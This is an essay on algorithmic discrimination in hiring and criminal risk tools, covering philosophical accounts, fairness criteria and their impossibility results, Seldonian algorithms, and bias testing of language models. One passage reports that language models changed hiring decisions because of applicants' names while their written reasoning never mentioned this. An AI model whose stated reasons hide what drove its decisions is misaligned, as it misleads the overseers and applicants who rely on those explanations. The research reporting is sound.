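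Other philosophers say that the man disrespected her. On one early version, discrimination is wrong because it rests on a false belief that some people have lower moral worth. But someone who mistreats people he knows are his equals shows no more respect than someone who believes they are inferior. Eidelson (2015) therefore argues that a person acts disrespectfully if he fails to give someone else's interests their proper weight when deciding, whatever he believes about her.

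Eidelson also argues that treating people as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have chosen to live. Suppose an applicant for the depot job spent her five-year gap running a food bank and described this in her application. A tool that counts only the length of the gap ignores some of the best evidence about her. The requirement doesn't rule out statistics, since every manager who reads a CV relies on generalisations.

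Software has no attitudes, so on Eidelson's account any disrespect must come from people. The managers who bought the depot tool may have failed to give women's interests equal weight when they decided not to check it, or they may have checked it carefully and been unlucky.

Hellman's account in *Demeaning and Wrongful Discrimination* suits machines better, because it doesn't depend on the discriminator's state of mind. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as less worthy of concern than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on its meaning in its social setting, not on whether they feel insulted.

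Stinson's exam hall, where alphabetical order happened to put mostly Asian students together, shows the difference. If the university had sent the same students there because they were Asian, the light and desks would have been just as good, but the arrangement would have been an insult. The US Supreme Court reasoned somewhat similarly in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), when it called separate schools "inherently unequal". An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that separating the children was wrong in itself, apart from any effect on their education. But if separation alone were the wrong, segregation would have wronged white children in the same way. Hellman's account can explain why it did not, because segregation demeaned only the Black children.

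Hellman's account also faces a difficulty, because people disagree about what an act means. Some will take the depot tool's treatment of employment gaps to mean that raising children counts for nothing, while others will see a clumsy formula. Hellman devotes a chapter to such disagreements. Thomsen, another philosopher, considers the arguments against her account overwhelmingly strong.

Even so, the argument against relying on harm alone holds, because it needs only one convincing case, and Harmless Termination is one. If the depot tool rejects a woman, she might find a better job the following week and never learn why she was turned down. The malfunction view gives the company a reason to fix the tool but doesn't explain why she has a complaint against the company.

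Completely harmless cases are probably rare, though. The health algorithm and the Dutch benefits system did a great deal of harm, which is enough to condemn them without a theory of disrespect. The theory matters more for demeaning portrayals, such as the search results Noble studied, where the insult may be clear even if nobody can show a measurable loss.

### Narayanan's case against the fairness movement

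Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and calls the experience "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that after about a decade the movement for algorithmic fairness has done very little to prevent harm from automated decisions. He blames its focus on whether a system treats some people worse than others.

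Narayanan gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no such gap, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit in future, or to scores that a defendant can't understand or challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* similarly separates the complaint of being treated worse than others from that of being treated worse than one should be.

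Narayanan thinks fairness became the main concern because it suited many groups. It gave computer scientists tidy mathematical problems and lawyers new puzzles under existing statutes. Journalists could write about it knowing that readers would quickly see what was wrong. Campaigners could present a dispute about redistribution as a technical correction, and companies found fairness less threatening than demands for deeper reform.

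His best example is hiring software. Suppliers advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, they have never let independent auditors check whether the products can predict job performance. When journalists tested a tool that scores video interviews, digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses to the same video raised its score substantially. A tool that scored people at random could give every group the same average and pass a bias audit.

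Narayanan says that such a tool would still demean applicants, who have to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. Employers mostly use these tools on retail and call-centre workers, and rarely on the psychologists and engineers who build them. No fairness measure applied to a single tool can detect this difference in who is assessed. Narayanan's objection is close to Hellman's idea, except that Narayanan counts being demeaned as a harm.

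He gives three reasons why such problems persist. The first is that the institution using the software is often already broken. Employers may not know how to pick good staff by any method, so he calls a fairness test for hiring software "a bandage for a bandage". The second is a lack of procedures for explaining decisions and hearing appeals, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. Organisations resist such procedures because running them requires staff, and saving on staff was often the reason for automating.

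The third is political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon used cost and efficiency data to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and the service reached white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. People disagree about how far a delivery company should make up for centuries of segregation. Narayanan says that scholars can devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer, and that the public has to decide.

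He would replace the study of fair algorithms with the study of "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organisations, including their rules, staff and software. A study of Kentucky shows why, since it found a disparity that an audit of the scores alone could not have found. After courts there introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

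Narayanan wants broad but fairly practical reforms. Organisations would have to state their goals openly before anybody built a model, and would weigh downsides that they now leave to intuition. In one study he cites, researchers asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention before trial, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed that risk. He also suggests that a welfare office might do more good by helping more people than by paying for a slightly more accurate model.

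His verdict on the movement is less well supported than his account of what it overlooks. His examples are well chosen, but there is no record of how employers and courts would have behaved without the movement. He credits it with forcing some real repairs, including changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a British police tool that may have flagged too many people from poorer areas. The revised health algorithm would be another. He also admits that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms.

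The essay is also awkward for the injustice view. If the main trouble with hiring software is that it doesn't work and degrades everyone who uses it, then critics who focus on discrimination miss most of the problem, whether they call discrimination a fault or an injustice.

### Safety as a form of administration

Narayanan's complaint about bias audits resembles a criticism of "AI safety". Chen, who drew the parallel with Truman's "right to safety", fears that the word "safety" turns structural problems into administrative ones.

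Audits could then keep campaigners busy while the constant surveillance and loss of workers' power that make AI profitable continued. In the depot case, an auditor might certify the tool every year without anyone asking why the company penalises people for having raised children. Chen agrees that AI should be safe and that many people are making it safer, but doubts that this will be enough.

The same danger arises with words other than "safety". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes an "ethical solutionism" in which organisations offer principles and fairness metrics as the answer to discrimination and leave its structural causes in place. According to Narayanan, companies have done much the same with fairness. Campaigners who replaced the word "safety" would probably face the same problem with the new word.

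Administration is not always a distraction, either. The Dutch families needed a workable way to appeal, which is an administrative procedure. It would not have resolved Chen's questions about power, but it could have saved some families from losing their homes.

### Whether a defect can also be an injustice

Critics of the injustice view reply that calling discrimination an "ethical problem" makes fixing it sound optional. Companies are expected to fix a dangerous fault, but may respond to an ethical concern just by publishing principles. Narayanan's account supports these critics. He says that companies recast demands for justice as "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" and satisfied them with technical tweaks. But this is an objection to the word "ethical", not to the claim that discrimination is unjust. US law has prohibited employers from discriminating by race or sex since the 1960s without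 classifying such discrimination as a defect.

A better reply is that institutions can have faults too. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues that social and technical components are equally involved in discriminating, and Dobbe's analysis of predictive policing includes the police. Benjamin's own phrase about flaws in a corrupted system uses the language of faults. If a hiring department can be faulty, step 5 of the argument fails, because someone who calls the depot tool's results a fault may look for the cause among the managers as well as in the code. This reply succeeds, but an engineer who calls a department faulty needs a standard for how it ought to treat people. If the company is content with its managers, she will have to get that standard from the law or from an idea of justice.

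The simplest reply is that something can be both defective and unjust. Suppose a landlord promptly fixes his white tenants' boilers but leaves his Black tenants' boilers broken. The landlord is discriminating, and we can object to that without denying that the boilers are defective.

Broussard seems to accept this. According to a review of her book *More Than a Glitch*, she distinguishes a glitch, which is fleeting, from a bug, which is substantial and "deserves attention". In Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023), she recommends testing software for bias as well as for whether it works, and says that a tool biased enough to be discriminatory perhaps shouldn't be used. She objects to treating discrimination as trivial, but calling it a defect doesn't imply that, since many defects are serious.

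The conclusion in step 4 is therefore false for many systems, but the warning in step 5 still has some force. A repairman who mends the boilers does useful and urgent work, but he doesn't decide what the landlord owes the tenants for a winter without heating, and he can't stop the landlord from leaving them without heating again next year.

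## Whether fairness can be specified precisely enough to fail

A repairman can tell that a boiler is broken because everybody agrees that boilers should heat water. Anyone who calls the depot tool broken needs a similar standard for how the tool should treat men and women. The malfunction argument depends on such a standard but doesn't establish that one exists.

Computer scientists have proposed many standards of fairness, but these conflict, and choosing between them seems to require a moral judgement. People who hold the injustice view can therefore say that the engineering label depends on an ethical one, as it did with the literacy tests. A defender of the narrow view could instead conclude that safety engineers should keep to harms they can define, such as burns and broken bones.

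### Four criteria

A fairness criterion is a measurable condition on a system's outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Brian Hedden has surveyed eleven statistical criteria, several of them closely related. Most of the debate concerns equal selection rates, equal error rates, equal predictive value and similar treatment of similar people.

Equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity, means that the system selects the same proportion of each group:

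P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Here P stands for a proportion and the vertical bar means "among". The depot tool fails this criterion because it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) thinks the criterion suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predictions of who will commit another crime.

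Equal error rates takes account of who is qualified. It has two parts, one for each kind of mistake:

P(selected | unqualified, group A) = P(selected | unqualified, group B)

P(rejected | qualified, group A) = P(rejected | qualified, group B)

The upper line gives false-positive rates, and the lower line gives false-negative rates. (The true-positive rate, the proportion of qualified people whom the system selects, is 1 minus the false-negative rate.) The depot tool fails again, since it rejects 50% of the qualified men and 70% of the qualified women. It has no false-positive rate, because all the applicants are qualified.

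Equal predictive value looks at the same decisions from the employer's side. If the tool selects somebody, that should be equally good evidence of ability whichever group the person belongs to:

P(qualified | selected, group A) = P(qualified | selected, group B)

The depot tool passes this test because everyone it selects is qualified, so its predictive value is 100% for both men and women. A tool can therefore mark women down and still satisfy one of the best-known fairness criteria.

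The remaining criterion compares individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system should treat any two people about as similarly as they are similar for the task in hand:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

In this formula, x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them, which runs from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are completely different. M(x) is the set of chances the system assigns to each outcome for x, and D measures how far apart two people's chances are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of an interview, the other must have a chance between 50% and 70%.

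Dwork and colleagues wanted to protect individuals because a company can equalise selection rates and still behave badly, for instance by deliberately picking the weaker candidates from a minority group and then pointing to their poor results. The criterion they propose depends entirely on the distance d between two people, and they admit that justifying a choice of d is among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They expect a regulator to impose d or a civil-rights organisation to propose it. The tool fails if d for the depot job depends only on ability, because an equally able man and woman are then at distance 0 and must have the same chance. But it may well pass if d treats a five-year gap in employment as a large difference.

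### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose that another employer receives applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 50 people are truly qualified, but in group B only 20 are, perhaps because fewer of them could afford the training. The employer's tool produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 4 |
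| Qualified and rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 76 |

The predictive value is 0.8 in both groups, since 40 of the 50 people selected from group A are qualified, as are 16 of the 20 selected from group B. The true-positive rate is also 0.8 in both, because the tool selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A and 16 of the 20 in group B. But the false-positive rate is 0.20 in group A, where the tool selects 10 of the 50 unqualified people, and 0.05 in group B, where it selects 4 of 80. An unqualified person from group A is therefore four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. The overall selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

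The employer can remove any one of these differences only by creating another. To raise group B's false-positive rate to 0.20, the tool would have to select 16 of the group's 80 unqualified members. Half of the people selected from group B would then be unqualified, and an employer who noticed would have a reason to distrust everyone selected from that group. To equalise the selection rates at 50%, the tool would have to select 50 people from group B, at least 30 of them unqualified.

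A short derivation shows that the conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be the base rate, the proportion of a group that is qualified, and let N be the size of the group. The number of qualified people the tool selects is N × p × TPR, where TPR is the true-positive rate. If the predictive value is PPV, then for every PPV qualified people it selects, it also selects 1 − PPV unqualified ones. The number of unqualified people it selects is therefore N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the total number of unqualified people, N × (1 − p), gives the false-positive rate:

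FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p is not, the false-positive rates generally have to differ.

Chouldechova published this relation to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica had complained that the tool's error rates were unequal, and its developer replied that its predictive values were equal. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. About 51% of the Black defendants had reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of the white defendants. If predictive values and true-positive rates were equal, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for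 white defendants.

The effect of a false positive depends on how people use the prediction. It helps a job applicant but may keep a defendant in jail for months. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence than everybody else. She shows that, among defendants who would not reoffend, the average gap in sentence between two groups equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference between the groups' false-positive rates. If a high-risk label added ten months and the false-positive rates were 0.20 and 0.05, these defendants would serve an average of 1.5 months more in the group with the higher rate.

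Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar theorem about scores that express a probability. They wanted the scores to be calibrated, so that among people in each group with a score of 30%, about 30% have the property being predicted. They also wanted people who have the property to receive the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who lack it. No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly. Even nearly meeting them requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The theorem also applies to human judgement, so a company can't avoid the problem by returning the decisions to its managers.

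(The formula for yes-or-no decisions allows slightly more. A tool that never selects an unqualified person has a predictive value of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in every group, even if it misses some of the qualified people.)

These exceptions matter for the depot tool because all 400 applicants are equally qualified. The base rates are therefore equal, and it is mathematically possible for a supplier to meet every criterion at once. The impossibility result is a real difficulty for COMPAS, but a supplier could not reasonably use it to excuse the depot tool's failure to meet the criteria.

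### The moral ideas behind the formulas

The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle which criterion to choose because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it supports both sides in the COMPAS dispute. Two defendants may be alike because they have the same risk score, or because neither will reoffend.

Hedden argues that calibration is the only statistical criterion fairness requires, because without it the same score would mean different things for different groups. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen replies that people don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Lazar and Stone propose a test that combines accuracy with justice. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that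 accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for everyone else. The test seems sensible, but an engineer would still need someone to decide what counts as unreasonable.

Whether to take base rates as given is also a moral question. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as being arrested again, so Benjamin's objection about selective policing applies to their base rates. In the example above, group B had fewer qualified applicants because training was expensive. An employer might reasonably treat that shortage as a fact about the labour market, but a government that sets the price of training probably shouldn't.

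Some critics doubt that the formulas are about fairness at all. Green and Hu, whom the encyclopedia quotes, say that anyone who takes a conflict between statistics to mean that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory". Chouldechova largely agrees, and calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The question also divides academic fields. Valença and de Souza Santos planned to ask software engineers and scholars in the human sciences which metrics they use to judge fairness, but dropped the question for the scholars because it did not apply to the scholars' work.

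Green and Hu are right that a formula isn't the same as fairness, but the conflict remains. A judge who wants to be fair to defendants still has to decide whether to worry more about unequal scores or unequal mistakes.

### Whether other safety standards are any different

Defenders of the malfunction view can reply that every safety standard contains a moral choice. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, calls safety "an essential ethical requirement in engineering design". The main safety standard for car electronics defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and no instrument can measure whether a risk is reasonable. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, complains that in practice the definition means only that a car is not dangerous enough for a recall, and compares this with food, where "non-toxic" is a lower standard than "edible".

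In 1976 Physics Today discussed William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* and explained that scientists can only measure or estimate risk, while the public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable. Safety standards for brakes depend on such a decision, yet engineers still call a brake failure a malfunction. A moral choice in a fairness standard therefore doesn't by itself rule out calling a breach of that standard a malfunction.

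This reply shows that a moral standard can be precise enough for engineering. But people who disagree about how safe a car's brakes should be nearly all agree that fewer deaths are better, and argue about how much to spend on preventing them. The dispute over COMPAS is different because equalising its error rates makes its predictive values less equal, so the two sides want to change it in opposite directions.

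But the difference is not absolute. American airbags in the 1990s saved many adults but killed some children, and regulators had to decide how to protect children without giving up too much protection for adults. They wrote new rules and treated the deaths as a safety problem throughout.

### Letting the law choose

Engineers could also leave the choice to legislators. The four-fifths rule sets a numerical threshold for equal selection rates, and suppliers of hiring tools often treat it as a fixed limit. The tool in the example above selects 20% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 0.4, so it falls well below the rule's threshold of 0.8 even though its predictive values and true-positive rates are equal for both groups.

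Failing the rule doesn't settle a legal case, so engineers have a test, but part of the decision is left to a court. The test is still very useful to them, and a supplier who ignored it would have little basis for complaining that fairness was too vague.

Most written requirements are much less precise. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan system that must ensure "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". An engineer can't test this because "treated fairly" could refer to approval rates, mistakes or something else, and "financial background" could include income and employment history, which lenders have good reasons to consider.

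Ramadan and colleagues argue that a usable requirement has to state at least:

- which people it protects
- which characteristics the system should not use to distinguish between them
- which information the system may use even if one group does worse as a result
- which notion of fairness the system must satisfy

Their example of permitted information is that blind people may not take a driving test. The requirement for the depot tool would have to specify whether employment gaps are permitted information, which the company and a rejected woman would disagree about.

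Writing a requirement for each component isn't enough. For example, a bank may have a legal duty to consider nationality when it checks customers for money laundering. If it then feeds the resulting risk score into a separate model that sets credit limits, nationality can affect how much people may borrow, even though the second model never received it as an input.

Ramadan and colleagues propose a "knowledge graph", a database of linked concepts that would cover fairness criteria, protected characteristics and the relevant laws. One tool, FairReq, would use it to help engineers write requirements, and another, FairCheck, would check designs and code against those requirements. Security engineers already use similar databases, which can update a system's requirements automatically when somebody discovers a weakness in an encryption method. The fairness version is a plan, and they report no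 results from it.

Engineers in Europe also face legal limits on testing for discrimination. The EU's AI Act provides for checks on whether high-risk systems could discriminate, but data-protection law restricts collecting the sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that those checks need. Although the Act makes a limited exception for detecting bias, a company that relies on it still has to ask people about the traits it promises not to use.

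### Seldonian algorithms

The best evidence that engineers can treat fairness like safety comes from a method that handles both in the same way. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, introduced "Seldonian" algorithms, which they named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the model that scores best on some objective, such as accuracy. A Seldonian algorithm also lets the user set a limit on undesirable behaviour and the maximum probability of breaking it:

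Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the training data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and g measures the undesirable behaviour, so that a value above zero breaks the limit. The user chooses δ. If δ is 0.05 and somebody repeated the training on many fresh sets of data, the algorithm would return a model that broke the limit at most 5% of the time. (This doesn't mean that 95% of applicants are treated fairly.)

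The people who design the algorithm have to make the guarantee hold, so the user doesn't need to know much about machine learning. Once they have done so, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The user writes down the limit, for example that the average errors for men and women may differ by no more than 0.05, and chooses δ.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses one part to find a candidate model that predicts well and seems likely to respect the limit.
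4. It uses the other part for a "safety test", which calculates how badly the candidate might behave on new data.
5. If the test gives enough confidence, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns the message "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a model chosen for looking fair on some data may have looked fair by luck.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overestimated the men's grades and underestimated the women's. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the researchers' introduction to the method, the gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept it within the limit of 0.05. In a further experiment, the researchers specified five fairness criteria in turn, and only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced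 all five.

They then applied the same approach to insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The limit was that a new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this limit, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data.

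Thomas and colleagues' algorithm limits sexist predictions in much the same way as it limits dangerously low blood sugar, which is clearly a safety matter. This supports the engineers who want to treat discrimination like any other hazard, but somebody still has to define the limit. Their definition of discrimination allowed predicted grades to be higher on average for one sex, provided that the errors were similar for both. A user who wanted equal average predictions would have to enter a different formula.

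The method also can't avoid the impossibility result. It returns "No Solution Found" if a user demands conflicting criteria, or asks for high confidence but provides little data. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies the approach to a different problem, producing a version of the data that other models can use without becoming unfair, and its method can return the same message. This is useful because a company is better off learning that it has asked for too much than unknowingly receiving a model that doesn't meet its fairness criteria.

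Other limits are more serious in practice. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained, so it cannot help a company that buys its hiring tool. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent behaviour the user never considered. The health algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so a limit on racial gaps in those predictions would not have ruled it out.

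### Whether people can reasonably disagree

The replies so far accept that somebody has to choose a criterion and argue that engineers can work with the choice. A philosophical objection concerns who may impose that choice on other people. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that many accusations of bias are themselves wrongful, in these steps:

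1. To call an algorithm biased in a law, an official guideline or a campaign is to demand that somebody fix it, compensate its victims or restrict its use.
2. People who exercise power over others may make such moral demands only if nobody could reasonably disagree with them, because otherwise they are merely imposing their will.
3. The usual definitions of bias assume that inequality is bad in itself and that it is wrong to contribute to an unjust situation in any way.
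4. People can reasonably reject both assumptions.
5. So accusations that rest on those definitions are wrong in such settings.

Two people disagree "reasonably" only if they would still disagree even if both reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and cared enough about morality. According to the paper, opponents of teaching evolution do not meet this standard, but libertarians who reject economic equality as a goal might.

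The paper's main example is an algorithm that detects a serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Trained staff find 90% of the cases. The algorithm finds 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everybody else. A strict egalitarian would object to the new gap, but someone who thinks justice means everybody having enough could see nothing wrong, since the algorithm is better than the staff for both groups. If it found only 89% of cases in the ethnic group, those patients would get worse care than before, and using it on them would be wrong under every reasonable theory.

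In a more complicated version, members of the group seldom attend screening, because past and present discrimination has left many in insecure jobs. They make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of referrals. The 97% algorithm would refer more of them than the staff do, but it would refer even more people from outside the group, so their share would fall to 7.1%. The paper accepts that the resulting distribution may be unjust. But people could reasonably think the government should deal with the causes, and that a doctor who uses the algorithm does nothing wrong.

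The paper therefore proposes a publicly justifiable standard. An algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, using it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

This standard is less permissive than it looks. It would probably cover the depot tool, because the paper argues that even libertarians should object to selection methods that burden one group and don't pick people who can do the job. One reason it gives is that such methods are inefficient and so breach a duty to shareholders. That is a strange basis for the women's complaint, because the complaint would presumably disappear if the owner held all the shares and didn't mind the inefficiency.

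A bigger problem is that the argument restrains an algorithm's critics more than its users. A bank that refuses someone a loan also exercises power over her, and she may reasonably reject the standard it applied. If reasonable disagreement is enough to rule out her accusation of bias, it is hard to see why it doesn't also count against the refusal. The case for restraining critics is even weaker when the user is a court, because keeping a defendant in jail because of a risk score is a much clearer imposition than calling the score biased.

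The eye-disease case nevertheless suggests a useful kind of specification, a minimum for every group. A hospital could require an algorithm to find at least 90% of cases in each one. Many safety limits are also minimums, and they avoid the impossibility result because it concerns equality. A sufficiently accurate system can reach a minimum on several measures for every group, even if the groups' figures still differ. However, the hospital would have to accept an algorithm that found 90% of cases in one group and 100% in another, which many people would call unfair.

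### What a specification can settle

The depot company could set its own requirement that, among applicants able to run a depot, the tool must select women at no less than nine-tenths of the rate at which it selects men. The requirement should also specify how much evidence is needed to decide whether the tool meets it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that comparing a single measured figure with a fixed threshold causes false alarms in small groups and can miss real differences in large ones.

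The tool's ratio is 0.6, so it fails. The engineer, the lawyer and the rejected women can all agree on that, whatever else they think about discrimination, and the supplier can't dismiss it as a matter of taste. In this sense, fairness can be specified precisely enough for a tool to fail the test.

But the company could just as easily have specified equal predictive value, and the tool would have passed. The formulas don't establish which requirement is better for this job, or who counts as able to run a depot. A company that wanted to keep women out could look for a criterion that its tool already met and publish the result. An engineer can explain what each criterion would allow, but the company has to defend its choice to the women who apply, and it would do better to attempt that defence before buying the tool than after they have lost interviews.

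## How testing differs under each view

Once the depot company has chosen a fairness requirement, somebody has to test whether the software meets it. The test depends on what sort of problem the tester takes discrimination to be. On the malfunction view, she runs prepared cases through the software and looks for wrong outputs. On the wide-safety view, she also examines the people and procedures around the software. On the injustice view, she starts with the people the company has turned away.

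Suppose that the company has dropped its old screening tool and bought a hiring assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads each CV alongside the job description, answers yes or no to an interview, and gives a few sentences of reasons. It has four problems that nobody at the company knows about:

- It says yes slightly more often to CVs with certain names.
- It marks down gaps in employment, because the company's instructions to it include examples of past decisions.
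- The recruiters trust it so much that they no longer read the CVs it rejects.
- Rejected applicants get a one-line email and have no way to ask for a second look.

### Changing one trait at a time

*Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, a program that tests other programs for discrimination. The tester first describes what a valid input looks like. For a simple screening tool, she might allow up to 40 years of experience and up to ten years out of work. Themis then invents applicants who fit the description and works through these steps:

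1. It runs an applicant through the software and records the decision.
2. It changes only a protected trait, such as sex, and runs the same applicant again.
3. It counts the applicants whose decision changed.

If the decision changes for 50 of 1,000 invented applicants, the score is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Using 4,000 applicants would halve that margin. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, the trait must have caused each change, because nothing else differed between the two runs. Trials of Themis by its developers showed that discrimination was common even in software explicitly designed to be fair.

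Themis would have given the company's old tool a score of zero, even though the tool passed 100 men and only 60 women. The tool never received anybody's sex, so Themis would have had nothing to change. Ramadan and colleagues explain that a similar program, FairTest, needs a set of real inputs instead of inventing its own. With the company's 400 applications and a record of each applicant's sex, FairTest could have revealed the link between sex and rejection. Someone using Themis could also have found the penalty for employment gaps by varying the gap instead of the sex, but only if she already suspected it.

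Few professional testers use such programs. In *Bita*, Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) blame broken software dependencies, thin documentation and designs that assume expertise in machine learning. In response, they built a chatbot, also called Bita, that checks a test plan for people it overlooks. For a sign-language translator, the chatbot flagged that the plan had no test cases with older signers or different signing speeds. Johnson and colleagues tried it only on simulated scenarios from two systems, so it is unclear whether it would help testers catch more discrimination.

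### Paired résumés and realistic details

Themis works best on software with a few well-defined inputs, but the new assistant reads whole CVs. A tester would therefore probably use paired CVs, making copies that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing how often the assistant recommends an interview for each name. Economists have long used this method to test human employers, most famously by comparing applicants called Emily and Greg with applicants called Lakisha and Jamal.

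Testers usually report the gap in interview rates, which can be smaller than the number of decisions that changed. If the assistant selects only the woman's copy for interview in 8 of 100 pairs and only the man's copy in 3, the name has changed 11 decisions, but the gap is 5 percentage points.

Early tests of this kind on language models, in 2023, found that bias mostly disappeared when the prompt told the model not to consider race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked in more realistic conditions. They used 111 real CVs from people in information technology, with names that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. For the realistic version, they added a company's name and location, and a description of its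 culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

In the simple version, the racial gap was no more than about 2 percentage points for any of the four openly available models they tested. When they added details about Meta, the gap for one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer just yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody under that instruction, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older version.)

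All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones. The gaps by sex were generally smaller and favoured women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. A year earlier, Wilson and Caliskan found a strong preference for white-associated names, using different models and a different task. Karvonen and Marks also cite a large study that found gaps of only 1 to 2 points. A company therefore can't infer from published results how its own assistant will behave, or even which group it will favour.

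The direction of the gap matters more on some views than on others. On the malfunction view, a preference for either group is the same defect, because a name is irrelevant to the job. US employment law also protects white applicants and men. But on Hellman's account, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and a preference for Black applicants may not demean white applicants the way a preference for white applicants would demean Black ones. A paired test only measures the gap, so it can't settle whether the direction matters.

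Reading the assistant's reasons would not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations in the biased conditions and found none that mentioned race or sex. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 of the CVs, changing the name changed the decision, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned this.

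Deleting the names does not fully solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also added membership of a college alumni group to anonymised CVs. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Editing the model from inside

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how the models represent race and sex. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. At each layer of the model, they took these steps:

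1. They averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women.
2. They took the difference between the two averages, rescaled it, and used it as a direction u with a length of 1.
3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
4. They moved every new activation v to the midpoint and left the rest of it unchanged:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In this formula, v·u is how far v lies along the direction. If the average is 2 for men and 6 for women, b is 4. Every activation, including one at 5.5, then moves to 4, which leaves the model with no information about sex along that direction.

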